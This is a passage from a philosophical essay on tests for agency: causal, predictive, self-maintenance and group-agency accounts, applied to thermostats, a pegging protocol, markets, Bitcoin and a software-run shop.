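The developers of protocols such as RAI want to remove human control step by step. By the causal test, this makes the system as a whole less of an agent, because the people were the part that adapted. Once they have gone, a program with a fixed rule keeps running but doesn't adapt when the consequences of its actions change. A protocol with a learning controller would keep some ability to adapt after its voters left, but only to the changes that its learning covers.

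### Predicting by goals

People recognised one another as agents long before anyone could run causal experiments, and they did it largely by prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of the mind on this. We predict a falling stone by using physics, and an alarm clock by assuming that it will work as its makers intended. We predict a chess player by assuming that she wants to win and can see the board, working out what she ought to do, and expecting her to do it. Dennett called this last method the *intentional stance*. On his account, a thing has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does this way.

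Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that goals can be more than useful fictions. He counted a pattern as real if it allows someone to describe or predict the details more efficiently than by listing them all. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One small cluster of lit cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid. A person who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a hundred steps without calculating any cells. The prediction can fail if the glider hits something, but it saves a great deal of work. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in human behaviour. Like a centre of gravity, they can't be found by cutting a body open, but a person can still be wrong about them.

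*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. An observer has a record of what a system did and two families of explanation for it. A *device* explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn". An *agent* explanation gives a goal and predicts that the system will act to achieve it, with some allowance for mistakes. The observer starts with even odds, calculates the probability of the record under each family, and multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities.

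They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device when it ran in circles for 25 steps. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favoured an agent, because a device would have been very unlikely to reach it at all.

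Two further results make the method look less neutral. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned away to another. The device explanation had better odds when the observer considered only agents with a single permanent goal, but the agent explanation had much better odds once the observer allowed for occasional changes of goal. In another run the triangle followed the walls and was classified as a device. The observer's list of possible goals contained only the four balloons, so it did not include staying near the wall. The odds measure how well the explanations the observer considers fit the behaviour, and Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective in this sense.

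They also apply the idea informally to three of Dennett's examples. "The stone wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it falls along a parabola, but physics does. A program that plays Go well may consist of a huge table of numbers that look arbitrary, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The thermostat sits between these two. "If the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple, so there is little reason to prefer either.

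Before the traders change, the pegging protocol is in much the same position as the thermostat. If anything, the device description is better, because it gives the exact size of each change. When $b$ turns negative, the two descriptions lead to different predictions. Suppose an observer who believes in the goal gives a 95 per cent chance that the program will now cut the rate and a 5 per cent chance that it will raise it, while an observer who believes in the rule gives the reverse. Each rise then multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 19, so three rises take them from even to nearly 7,000 to 1.

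The intentional stance attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given what it has observed. This makes it hard to defend the goal of a one-dollar price by saying that the program mistakenly believes higher rates will help. People often act on mistaken beliefs, but this program has now observed three rate rises followed by three price falls. Each further rise makes that belief harder to reconcile with the record, while the rule still predicts perfectly.

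### How much does a goal predict?

Orseau and colleagues give odds on whether something is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a particular goal predicts a system's choices, compared with guessing at random. For a single choice among $n$ options, their measure comes to

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi'(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

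Here $\pi$ is what the system actually does, $D$ is its choice, $S$ is the situation it observes, and $U$ is the supposed goal. Each $\pi'$ is a model of something that pursues $U$ with a given level of success and is otherwise as random as possible. The observer picks the model that best predicts the system's actual choices. Because the models cover many levels of success, a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal.

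If a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's choices is then $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln\tfrac12 = -0.69$ for random guessing between the two options. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

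A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location perfectly predicts the mouse's movements. The same thing happens in the pegging protocol if each step is treated as a choice between raising and cutting the rate, and counts as a success when the price moves towards a dollar. The program succeeds every time with the ordinary traders and fails every time with the reversed traders, but scores 0.69 in both cases. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a minus sign to anything that does worse than chance, which would change the program's score with the reversed traders to −0.69. With or without the minus sign, the program still counts as strongly tied to the target under this measure when the traders have reversed, whereas under the causal test the same behaviour is proof that the program is not pursuing the target at all.

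The causal test seems the better guide here. As long as $b$ stays positive, a fixed rule and a learning controller can make exactly the same choices and get the same score, so nobody could tell them apart without changing the consequences or looking at the code. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes a system only under the conditions tested, and they suggest also applying it under interventions.

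Unlike the causal test, their measure captures how much evidence of a goal a given success provides. In one experiment, a program had to reach a goal area on a windy grid beside a cliff. As the goal area grew from one square to four, the best policy scored lower for that goal, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. Similarly, if a token's price stays between $0.997 and $1.003, that is good evidence that something is working to keep it there, but it might stay between $0.50 and $1.50 without any effort.

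However, random guessing is a low standard to beat. If we treat the marble's direction of roll as a choice and the bottom of the bowl as its goal, the marble also scores 0.69. A high score means that a goal predicts better than chance, but not necessarily better than physics. Orseau and colleagues' method sets a higher standard, because the agent explanation has to beat a device explanation.

### A market under a price cap

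A market arguably passes tests of this kind. Suppose a government caps the price of coffee at $2 a pound after a frost that would otherwise have raised it to $3. The price stays at $2, but queues form outside the shops, some sellers quietly mix in cheaper beans, and some buyers pay extra under the counter. If the government bans the trade, smugglers take it over. When a currency collapses, people go on trading in foreign notes or cigarettes. Whatever anyone blocks, trade seems to continue some other way, and it recovers after disruptions that nobody expected it to survive.

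This gives a list of observable criteria: the pattern persists, it responds differently to different kinds of interference, past events affect its later behaviour, and it recovers after a shock. We would readily use similar criteria for an animal, and none of them requires a mind or a headquarters. A market does well on all of them. It is still hard to say firmly whether the market is an agent, because the traders' own aims would produce the same observations. When a man gives a shopkeeper an extra dollar for coffee, he wants the coffee and the shopkeeper wants the dollar. Neither is trying to make sure that coffee goes to whoever will give up the most for it.

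The causal test separates these explanations better than the list does. If shops drew lots for coffee instead of serving people in order, nobody would bother to arrive early, so the people in the queue adapt to what queuing achieves. To test the market, we have to reverse the effect of prices on the shortage. This would happen if buyers came to think expensive coffee was better, so that a higher price made them want more of it. A price rise would then widen the gap between the coffee on offer and the coffee people want. If the market were aiming to close that gap, prices should start to fall in a shortage. But a seller who has too little coffee and customers who like high prices has good reason to charge more. The traders pursue their own profit before and after the change, but the market stops closing the gap, much as the marble stops returning to the centre.

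MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a similar result. They prove that nothing can score above zero for a goal it cannot affect. A grower who sells ten sacks a year has no effect on the world price of coffee, so she cannot be goal-directed towards that price, however closely she watches it. She may score highly for her own income. If we treat the market price itself as a choice and the shortage as its target, the score will be high in ordinary conditions. But an economist with supply and demand curves would predict the same movements without mentioning a goal, and would also have predicted what happened when buyers changed their minds.

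### Does the answer depend on who draws the boundary?

All of these verdicts depended on choices about what to count as the system and which variables to include. Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate the problem. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds the thermometer from it, and the reading is either correct or not. If a researcher includes all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and the correct reading as the goal. If she leaves out the blueprint, it labels the thermometer as the decision, and if she leaves out the reading, it labels the thermometer as the goal. Similarly, if she left out the people who wrote the pegging protocol's code, the procedure would attribute their decision to the program.

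MacDermott and colleagues find another weakness in the causal test, which is that it depends on labelling some variables as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse with the same cheese counts as an agent if the diagram includes mechanism variables, but not if it omits them.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They start from four conditions: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of it. They argue that a person has to make a choice about each condition before we can say whether a system meets it. A boundary around a man with a stick may include the stick or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having exactly that goal, and a rock can count as having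 the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Adapting depends on what counts as a change. A program that gives different outputs for different inputs is adapting if we look at the outputs, but it is following one unchanging function if we look at the whole table of inputs and outputs. They call such a set of choices a *reference frame*.

They present this as a philosophical argument and say that a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof, are still to come. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view would make agency depend on somebody's perspective, when it ought to be an objective feature of the system. They look instead at how a system processes information, and require that its own activity change the rules by which it transforms its inputs. The learning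 controller meets this requirement and the fixed protocol does not. They consider the requirement necessary but not sufficient for agency. But it has the same problem, because a thermostat's place in their hierarchy evidently depends on what one includes in the description. Their paper puts classical on/off thermostats in the lowest class, which has no memory, and puts "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch the heating on and off, in the class above.

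The answers are still not arbitrary, because a verdict about agency can be wrong once somebody has stated the frame. Speed works the same way. A passenger who walks forward through a train at 5 kilometres an hour may be moving at 105 relative to the track. Both speeds are correct, but 40 would be wrong relative to either the train or the track. Within the frame "program alone, reversal of $b$", the fixed protocol does not adapt, whatever conclusion anyone prefers. The researchers who draw different diagrams of the thermometer would also agree about every experiment. For example, they would all expect a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. They differ only over which step to call the decision.

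The comparison with speed is imperfect, because physics has an exact rule for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and no one has such a rule for agency. Abel and colleagues also go too far when they call the choice of frame arbitrary, because several boundaries can be reasonable without being equally good for every purpose. A boundary around the program suits someone who wants to know tomorrow's borrowing rate, while someone who wants to know whether anybody will repair the rule should include the voters. If the boundary takes in the traders as well, then $b$ is a fact about the inside of the system, so reversing it changes the system itself and no longer tests how the system responds to its surroundings.

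Some things also get the same classification almost wherever we draw the boundary. A person adapts to changed consequences with or without a stick, while the rock does not adapt with or without the pipe. The choice of frame matters most for intermediate cases, including the pegging protocol. We can therefore accept that agency is relative, provided that whoever calls something an agent specifies the system, the effects and the range of changes they have in mind.

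### Verdicts on the four cases

An ordinary **thermostat**, with the boundary drawn at its casing, is not an agent by the causal test and is a borderline case by the predictive one. A thermostat that measures how quickly the house warms up, and starts the boiler earlier when a window is broken, does slightly better. It adapts to changes in how much the boiler warms the house, but it still couldn't adapt if the boiler began to cool the house.

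The **pegging protocol** with a fixed rule fails the causal test, and the rule predicts its behavior at least as well as the goal does. The protocol and its voters together pass, but because of the voters. With a learning controller, the program could pass without the voters for changes it can learn about. "It will do whatever brings the price back to a dollar" would then be a better prediction than any simple rule about when the rate goes up.

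The open market is not an agent with respect to the balance of supply and demand, because nothing in it would lower prices if raising them made shortages worse. The aims of the many agents in it explain why it usually recovers but sometimes doesn't.

The **software-managed company** is the strongest candidate of the four. Nobody could predict what the San Francisco shop will do from the billions of numbers inside a language model, so "it is trying to run a profitable shop" may well be the best description available, as "it wants to win" is for the Go program. To pass the causal test, the company must also change its choices when their consequences change. Suppose Luna learns by email that a supplier now charges for returns, so every unsold candle costs the shop money. If Luna orders as many candles as before, it fails the test. If it orders fewer, it has adapted, even though the model's internal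 numbers are the same as before and the policy is frozen on Kenton and colleagues' strictest reading.

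## The view that an agent must maintain itself

Some biologists and philosophers think that an agent has to keep acting in order to go on existing, and that its most basic goals come from that need. A bacterium that keeps swimming away from its food starves, but the language model behind Luna would be unchanged if the San Francisco shop closed. On this view, that difference decides whether a goal is a system's own.

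The view grew out of work by the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-making. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and without it the chemicals would drift apart and the reactions would stop.

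Self-making does not by itself imply a purpose. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, traces the purposive reading of self-making to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela, which drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas had argued that a lifeless thing lasts by inertia, whereas a living thing lasts only because it keeps doing something. Tomczyk (2024) explains in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a system could still go on rebuilding itself without being able to respond when conditions got worse. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added that an agent must adapt.

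### Three conditions

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned these ideas into three conditions. The first, *individuality*, requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a workplace only because somebody treats them as one. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

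The second condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the system is the source of its activity. Barandiaran and his co-authors decided against defining the source as whatever supplies the energy, because the soaring bird that the 1943 paper counted as passive still seems to be doing something. Statistics don't settle it either, because a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in much the same way on the way down. The difference lies in how the descent began, so they wrote

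$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S).$$

$S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ the state of its environment. The first two equations describe symmetrically how each affects the other under a set of conditions $Q$. The third is asymmetric because the agent changes $p$, which stands for some of the conditions in $Q$, for some period $T$. The diver's muscles change her situation from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then moves her. A pegging protocol arguably does something similar when it changes the rate at which traders can borrow.

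Researchers can measure how far a movement comes from within, at least in very small systems. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved simulated creatures with brains of at most eight nodes, which had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. In creatures with one sensor instead of two, the inner nodes contributed more to the immediate causes of movement and the sensor contributed less, because a creature that senses less has to rely more on memory. By the same reasoning, a pegging program that kept a running total of past errors would act more from within than one that responded only to the present price, but it would have no more at stake.

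The third condition, *normativity*, is that an agent acts according to a norm that comes from its own organisation and can fail to meet that norm. A planet, by contrast, can't fail to follow its orbit. A marble can rest in equilibrium at the bottom of a bowl, but a cell in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) therefore describes agents as systems in which goals replace equilibria.

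Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases, of which only the last passes all three:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity serve a norm of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it helps the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
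| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their full definition derives all three from one kind of organisation. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on another and supports another, so that any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also depends on its environment, and it changes how it interacts with that environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. A candle flame meets the first part of the definition, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it fails the second because it does nothing to counter a shortage of wax.

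This definition is attractive because it explains where goals come from. The other tests identify a goal from a stored target or from behaviour, so critics can object that someone else put the goal there. A bacterium needs food to survive, so starving is bad for it even if nobody has given it a goal.

But people often act against their own survival. A hunger striker is plainly an agent, though refusing to eat doesn't maintain her body. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that the self-sustaining network need not be biological, since they also allow patterns of brain activity, habits and social practices. On that reading, the strike may sustain her life as a campaigner. But this reply makes the definition much looser. Smoking is a habit that sustains itself, because each cigarette helps to bring on the craving for the next. Yet it would be odd to call the habit an agent inside the smoker,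 since it is the smoker who walks to another shop when the nearest one runs out of cigarettes.

### What a thermostat has to lose

The parts of a thermostat don't keep each other in existence, and they form a unit only because a manufacturer put them in one case. A thermometer removed from a thermostat will probably still work in ten years, whereas an enzyme outside its cell soon breaks down, and nothing replaces it. Nothing is at stake for the thermostat, either. If the heating fails and the pipes burst, the owner's kitchen floods, but the thermostat is no worse off.

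A thermostat could be set up so that its own operation keeps it running. Suppose that one in an Antarctic hut runs on a battery that dies in the cold, and that the heater recharges the battery. The heater then depends on the thermostat, the thermostat on the battery, and the battery on the heater. If the hut freezes, all three stop for good. Read literally, the 2009 definition seems to include this device as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues give a partial answer in a note, which says that a part that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the whole system, acts on that system as an outside constraint. The thermostat follows such a norm, because it would still hold the hut at 20 degrees if the ageing battery came to need 25.

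López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, give a more direct reason to exclude it. They hold that feedback is not enough, because a living agent also produces and maintains the things through which it acts. A bacterium makes the receptors that detect sugar and the motors that move it. The thermostat in the hut keeps its battery warm, but it can't build a new sensor or heater when the old one breaks, so someone else has to supply them.

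They place the 2009 definition among theories that make agency too easy to achieve by equating it with robust goal-seeking. This criticism is harsh, since the definition already requires a self-sustaining network, but the thermostat in the hut shows why one might want a stricter one. Their own account gives time a larger role. A cell's motor eventually wears out, so other processes must replace it before it fails. They also distinguish self-maintenance from agency, which begins when a system uses its present state to prepare for what is coming. A bacterium, for example, might turn back when the sugar starts to thin, before it is starving. They accept that a synthetic, non-living system could count as an agent if it did all these things.

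### A feedback model that claims to pass

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue that a certain type of feedback system can meet all three of the 2009 conditions. The lower level of their model contains quantities that vary smoothly, such as the strengths of connections in a brain. The upper level contains symbols that spell out an equation for the lower level to satisfy.

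One of their equations is $XY = YX$, where $X$ and $Y$ are neural networks. It holds when a signal comes out the same whichever network processes it first. Any difference counts as an error, and feedback adjusts the connections until the error disappears. Then a separate law at the upper level rewrites the equation, which creates a new error, and the system starts to move again. If the equation never changed, the lower level alone would determine everything that happened.

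Ohmura and his co-authors identify this upper law with the "I" that begins an action. They conclude that the model has individuality because it contains an initiator, asymmetry because the initiator acts on the lower level but is not produced by it, and normativity because the system generates targets for its own feedback.

This changes what the first condition means. In 2009, individuality was about how a system makes its own boundary, a question that Ohmura and colleagues set aside. They also admit that it is not yet clear how a system could form *meaningful* goals. A heating controller that keeps the bedroom as warm as the hall and then, on an internal schedule, switches to keeping it warmer than the hall would come close to their model. It would start each change itself, but it would have no more at stake than any other thermostat. The model may well explain how a system switches between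 goals, but it doesn't explain why any of them should matter to the system, which is the gap that Ferreira found in feedback accounts generally.

### Markets and Bitcoin as self-maintaining systems

Economic systems seem to have more at stake than a heating controller. A market that stops attracting traders ceases to exist, and what keeps traders coming is largely what other traders do there. McQuade (2019), in *Organization, Anticipation, and Closure in Markets and Science*, builds this into a theory by borrowing from the biologist Robert Rosen, whose work also underlies *A Matter of Time*. McQuade describes a market as three processes:

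$$x: O, S \to M, \qquad e: M \to C, \qquad p: C, R, O \to O.$$

Exchange ($x$) turns goods $O$ and people's preferences $S$ into a structure of prices $M$. Entrepreneurship ($e$) turns prices into plans $C$. Production ($p$) turns plans, resources $R$ and existing goods into new goods, which people then exchange. Each process supplies something that another needs, so the three form a closed loop, although resources and preferences come from outside it.

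McQuade also claims that the market anticipates. He treats prices as a model of the market's surroundings, which trading keeps up to date and entrepreneurs use to plan ahead. For example, a coffee grower sees a high price after a frost in another country and plants trees that will not bear fruit for several years. She is betting on the future, using a price that carries some information about harvests she has never seen.

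Bitcoin is an even better candidate. It is a digital currency that no company runs, and thousands of computers keep copies of a shared record of payments. The owners of some of these computers, called miners, compete to add the next batch of payments to the record, and the program rewards the winner with new coins and fees. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle argued in 2016 that Bitcoin is a form of life because it pays people to keep it running.

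Bitcoin is more like a living cell than it may seem. The coins are valuable partly because the record is secure, the record is secure because miners work on it, and miners work on it because the coins are valuable. If any of these failed, the others would tend to run down, much as the reactions and the membrane do in a cell. The program also makes mining easier when miners leave. The 2009 conditions don't require feelings, so it is no objection that Bitcoin wouldn't mind dying, and a bacterium may not mind either.

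### What the system makes and what it buys

Bitcoin produces its coins and, through its miners, its transaction record. The coins it issues pay for the miners' electricity and computing equipment. Some of that equipment is chips that can only be used for mining, so in a sense these payments produce Bitcoin's own parts. But Bitcoin doesn't pay the programmers who repair its code. They are volunteers or are paid by donors and companies.

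A market produces even less of what keeps it going. It generates its own prices and plans, but not the people who trade. McQuade concedes that a living system generates whatever does its work, whereas a market relies on the purposes of its participants. He also takes property, contract and the institutions that enforce them as given. An enzyme falls apart outside its cell, but traders can outlast a particular market, for example by selling tea if there is no longer a market for coffee.

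Defenders of self-maintaining social systems have tried to avoid this problem by changing what counts as a part. Tomczyk describes how the sociologist Niklas Luhmann treated a social system as made of communications, not people. In a market, the parts would then be offers and sales, each of which prompts others. An unanswered offer soon goes stale, so these parts do run down on their own. But as Tomczyk reports, the systems theorist John Mingers objected that Luhmann never explained how communications arise from the people who make them. The objection applies to sales too, because a sale of coffee at $3 a pound doesn't produce the next sale unless somebody reads the price and wants coffee.

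The defender's best reply is that organisms also depend on outside supplies. Human beings can't make vitamin C, and a hermit crab lives in a shell that another animal grew. Both Barandiaran and colleagues and López-Díaz and Gershenson insist that a living system is open to matter and energy, so Bitcoin's need for electricity is no more an objection than a bacterium's need for sugar. The rule also can't be that an organism must make all its working parts, because the hermit crab doesn't make its shell.

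The reply only partly succeeds, because the crab finds and changes its shell with a body that it built itself. Without the things that people make, install or repair for their own reasons, Bitcoin would be only a file. It is more like a virus, which brings instructions to a cell and relies on the cell's machinery to carry them out. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a virus is not autonomous on its own, though it takes part in agent-like processes within its host. Bitcoin's host is a society with power stations, chip factories and people who want money.

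Bitcoin contributes more to its own maintenance than a kitten warmed by its mother does, because its payments give miners a reason to act. One could also treat Bitcoin and its miners as a single system, as the philosopher Fred Cummins, whom Tomczyk discusses, did with the cat and her kittens so that the system included its source of warmth. The larger system meets the self-maintenance requirement more easily, but living people do most of the maintenance.

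It is also hard to say what would count as Bitcoin's death. Suppose the coins became worthless and the last miner switched off, but a year later a hobbyist restarted the program from an old copy. Bitcoin might have died, or it might only have been dormant, like a dry seed. But a seed sprouts when water reaches it, while the copy does nothing until somebody decides to run it. In 2017, some users broke away and began to keep a separate record. Which of the two was Bitcoin depended on which one people kept calling Bitcoin, whereas both halves of a divided bacterium are bacteria whatever people call them.

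A market's death is clearer, but the market does little to prevent it. If disease killed every coffee tree, coffee trading would end, though most of the traders would survive. If a government banned the trade instead, smugglers would continue it for their own profit. Neither outcome depends on anything the market does to save itself.

### Who has something at stake?

On this view, a thermostat is not an agent, because people made it, keep it running and bear the loss when it breaks. Even the thermostat in the Antarctic hut only imitates a cell's circular dependence.

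The survival of the **pegging protocol** also depends little on what it does. After a token collapses, its program can go on calculating a borrowing rate that nobody uses. The token's circulation is more precarious, since people hold it partly because they expect others to accept it, but the holders and borrowers keep it circulating for their own purposes. Adding a controller that learns wouldn't make the protocol maintain itself. The controller would adapt to how its actions affected the price, but its survival still wouldn't depend on the price. A protocol that paid for its own computers and repairs out of its fees would come closer to maintaining itself, and would raise the same questions as Bitcoin.

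The open market has the circular organisation that McQuade describes, but it doesn't produce its traders. It also has no norm of its own by which events could be good or bad for it. A frost that triples the price of coffee may ruin a grower and please a speculator, but trading continues.

The **software-managed company**, the strongest candidate under the causal and predictive tests, does less well here. A company can run out of money, which is more like death than anything that can happen to an ordinary thermostat. But the San Francisco shop began with its founders' $100,000, and they could choose to cover its losses. If they instead promised no more money and made the shop pay for Luna's computing out of its sales, ordering too many candles could shut down the process that had ordered them. That would be a real stake, though the founders would have arranged it and could undo it, and the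 shop still couldn't build or repair the model that ran it. Tomczyk accepts some groups as agents, but only because their living members supply the activity and the norms. Replacing a company's managers with software removes some of those members, so on this view it makes the company a weaker candidate for agency.

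## The view that an organisation acts when it judges as a unit

The people in a company often disagree about decisions such as whether to lease a second shop, but the company either takes the lease or doesn't. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an influential account of how people who disagree can make up one agent. They argue that some organisations form their own judgments and aims, which may differ from those of most members.

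*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent of any kind. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings based on both. A person meets all three when they believe there is tea in the kitchen, want tea and go to get some.

Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, adds that an agent must be able to pursue its goal in varied circumstances. He thinks it implausible to call a sunflower an agent, because it responds only to the changing angle of the sun. But he accepts as an agent a simple robot that stands up fallen bottles and cups, because it has to adjust its movements to the size, shape and position of each one.

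A group can act together without meeting this requirement. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach the child. We can't tell from anything about the group what it would have done for a child on a crumbling cliff. We can only guess what these particular people would have thought of. A company or club, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans, and these keep working when some of the members change. It also has to keep its judgments consistent over time. A board that learns in March that its sales forecast was wrong should revise the plans it based on that forecast.

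### Three directors and a second shop

Consistency is harder for a group than it sounds. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla, the directors of a coffee company, agree that it should open a second shop if and only if there are enough customers nearby and the rent is affordable.

| Director | Enough customers? | Affordable rent? | Open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | No |
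| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the board, voting by majority, accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. It cannot give the landlord a reason for turning down the lease, because it has voted down both possible reasons.

Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) traces it to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who found it in courts with several judges. Two of three judges may find that the defendant's negligence caused an injury, and a different two may find that he owed the victim a duty of care. He is then liable if the court goes by these two findings, but not if the judges vote directly on liability.

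The pattern isn't a freak. If each director answered both premises by tossing a coin, the majorities would clash in 6 of the 64 possible votes, or about 9 per cent. On a very large board the figure would approach 25 per cent, because each premise would pass half the time while only about a quarter of the directors accepted both. (Real directors don't toss coins, and people who discuss a question first may agree more often.)

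A *premise-based procedure* removes the inconsistency. The board votes only on the customers and the rent, then deduces from those votes whether to open the shop. The company opens it, even though two of the three directors, Anna and Ben, think it shouldn't. In List and Pettit's view, the judgment that the shop should open therefore belongs to the company and cannot simply be a report of what most of its directors think.

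A group can even reach a judgment that every member rejects. Pettit imagines a firm owned by its three workers, who will give up a pay rise to buy protection against electric shocks if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker denies only one of these premises, and each denies a different one. Every premise therefore passes by two votes to one, and the procedure commits the firm to a sacrifice that all three oppose.

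The coffee company could instead vote only on the shop and ignore the reasons. That works until a later decision depends on those reasons. If the board decided in January that there were enough customers and in March that the rent was affordable, a vote against the shop in June would contradict its earlier decisions. Pettit argues that any group that keeps making decisions by majority will eventually face this problem, even if its members never discuss their reasons.

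Changing how votes are counted does not fully solve the problem, because List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for connected questions of this sort can meet four requirements at once. Moen (2023) lists them in *Groups as fictional agents*. The procedure must accept any consistent set of judgments from each member, give all members equal weight, decide every question in the same way and only by the votes on that question, and always produce complete and consistent answers. The premise-based procedure fails the third requirement because it decides about the shop without counting members' opinions about the shop.

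Pettit suggests treating each vote as provisional. The members vote, check the result against earlier votes and, if it conflicts with them, discuss which vote to give up. In June the directors could open the shop after all, or change their minds about the customers or the rent. The votes don't determine which they should choose, so the directors have to decide for the company. If nobody gives way, the group fails as an agent.

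Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. Its members have to start reasoning as a unit, and it is hard to see how they could do that together unless they were already an agent. But the strangers on the beach formed their chain without being a group agent. People can presumably adopt a voting procedure in much the same way, each agreeing to it because the others do.

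### Are group agents fictions?

Moen accepts that majorities can clash but denies that this shows there is an additional agent. He relies on the principle that we should credit a system with no more of a mind than we need to explain what it does. If the directors' beliefs and desires are enough to explain the company's decision, the company's own beliefs are at best a useful fiction.

He argues that individuals remain in control whatever the procedure. Anna, who thinks the company can't afford the shop, can stop the premise-based procedure from approving it if she knows how the others will vote. She votes that there are too few customers, although she believes there are enough. The premise about customers then fails by two votes to one, and the shop stays closed. The company's official view is now that there are too few customers, which only Ben believes. Whoever sets the agenda has power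 too. A chair can call a vote on the premises to get the shop opened, or on the shop itself to block it.

Pettit concedes much of this. In a note citing Moen, he says that the members remain ultimately in charge and that group agency doesn't take away their power. He claims only that the group's view on a question doesn't simply follow from the members' views on it, and that the members have to choose between several consistent positions when their votes conflict. On this reply, a group can have a mind of its own even though it consists of people.

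List gives a separate argument for taking group agents literally. Physicists believe in gravity because they can't explain certain things without it. Economists explain firms, and political scientists explain states, as agents that pursue goals. If they can't explain firms and states any other way, List says, we have a provisional reason to believe that these really are agents. Moen replies that social scientists can explain them in other ways. He adds that theorists who model countries as agents usually regard this as a helpful simplification.

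The discursive dilemma alone doesn't establish List and Pettit's view, because people can produce a result that none of them wants without creating an agent that wants it. For example, two people in a corridor may keep stepping aside in the same direction. What an organisation does over the years is better evidence. Suppose the three directors open the shop, record their reasons and then retire. Their successors close it when the customers stop coming, because the company's stated policy was to keep the shop open only while it had enough customers. Someone who knew the policy could have predicted the closure without knowing who the new directors were.

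Each new director no doubt had her own reasons for following the policy, as Moen could reply, but the policy allows the same prediction with much less information, which was Dennett's test for a real pattern. If the directors regularly misreport their opinions to get their way, their private aims predict the decisions better, and the company's supposed beliefs are not needed. Some companies may therefore be agents while others with similar written rules are not.

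### Must the members be human?

In his 2023 paper, Pettit defines group agency as what people exercise when they combine to pursue shared goals in varied situations. The members must go along with the organisation intentionally, at least in the sense of knowing that what they do contributes to it, but they don't have to be willing. A worker who takes a factory job because she would otherwise starve still knows she is helping to run the factory.

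Pettit contrasts this with ants and bees, which contribute to a colony more or less automatically. He also calls their colonies group agents, though of another kind, so his view allows for group agents without human members. But he claims that *people* can't form one as ants do, because we think of what people do for an organisation as actions they can answer for, not as reflexes.

List goes further and treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware. On his account, agency depends on whether a system meets the three conditions, not on what it is made of. He notes, however, that people make up a group agent, so their attitudes and actions indirectly determine the group's, whereas people usually only design an AI system and start it running.

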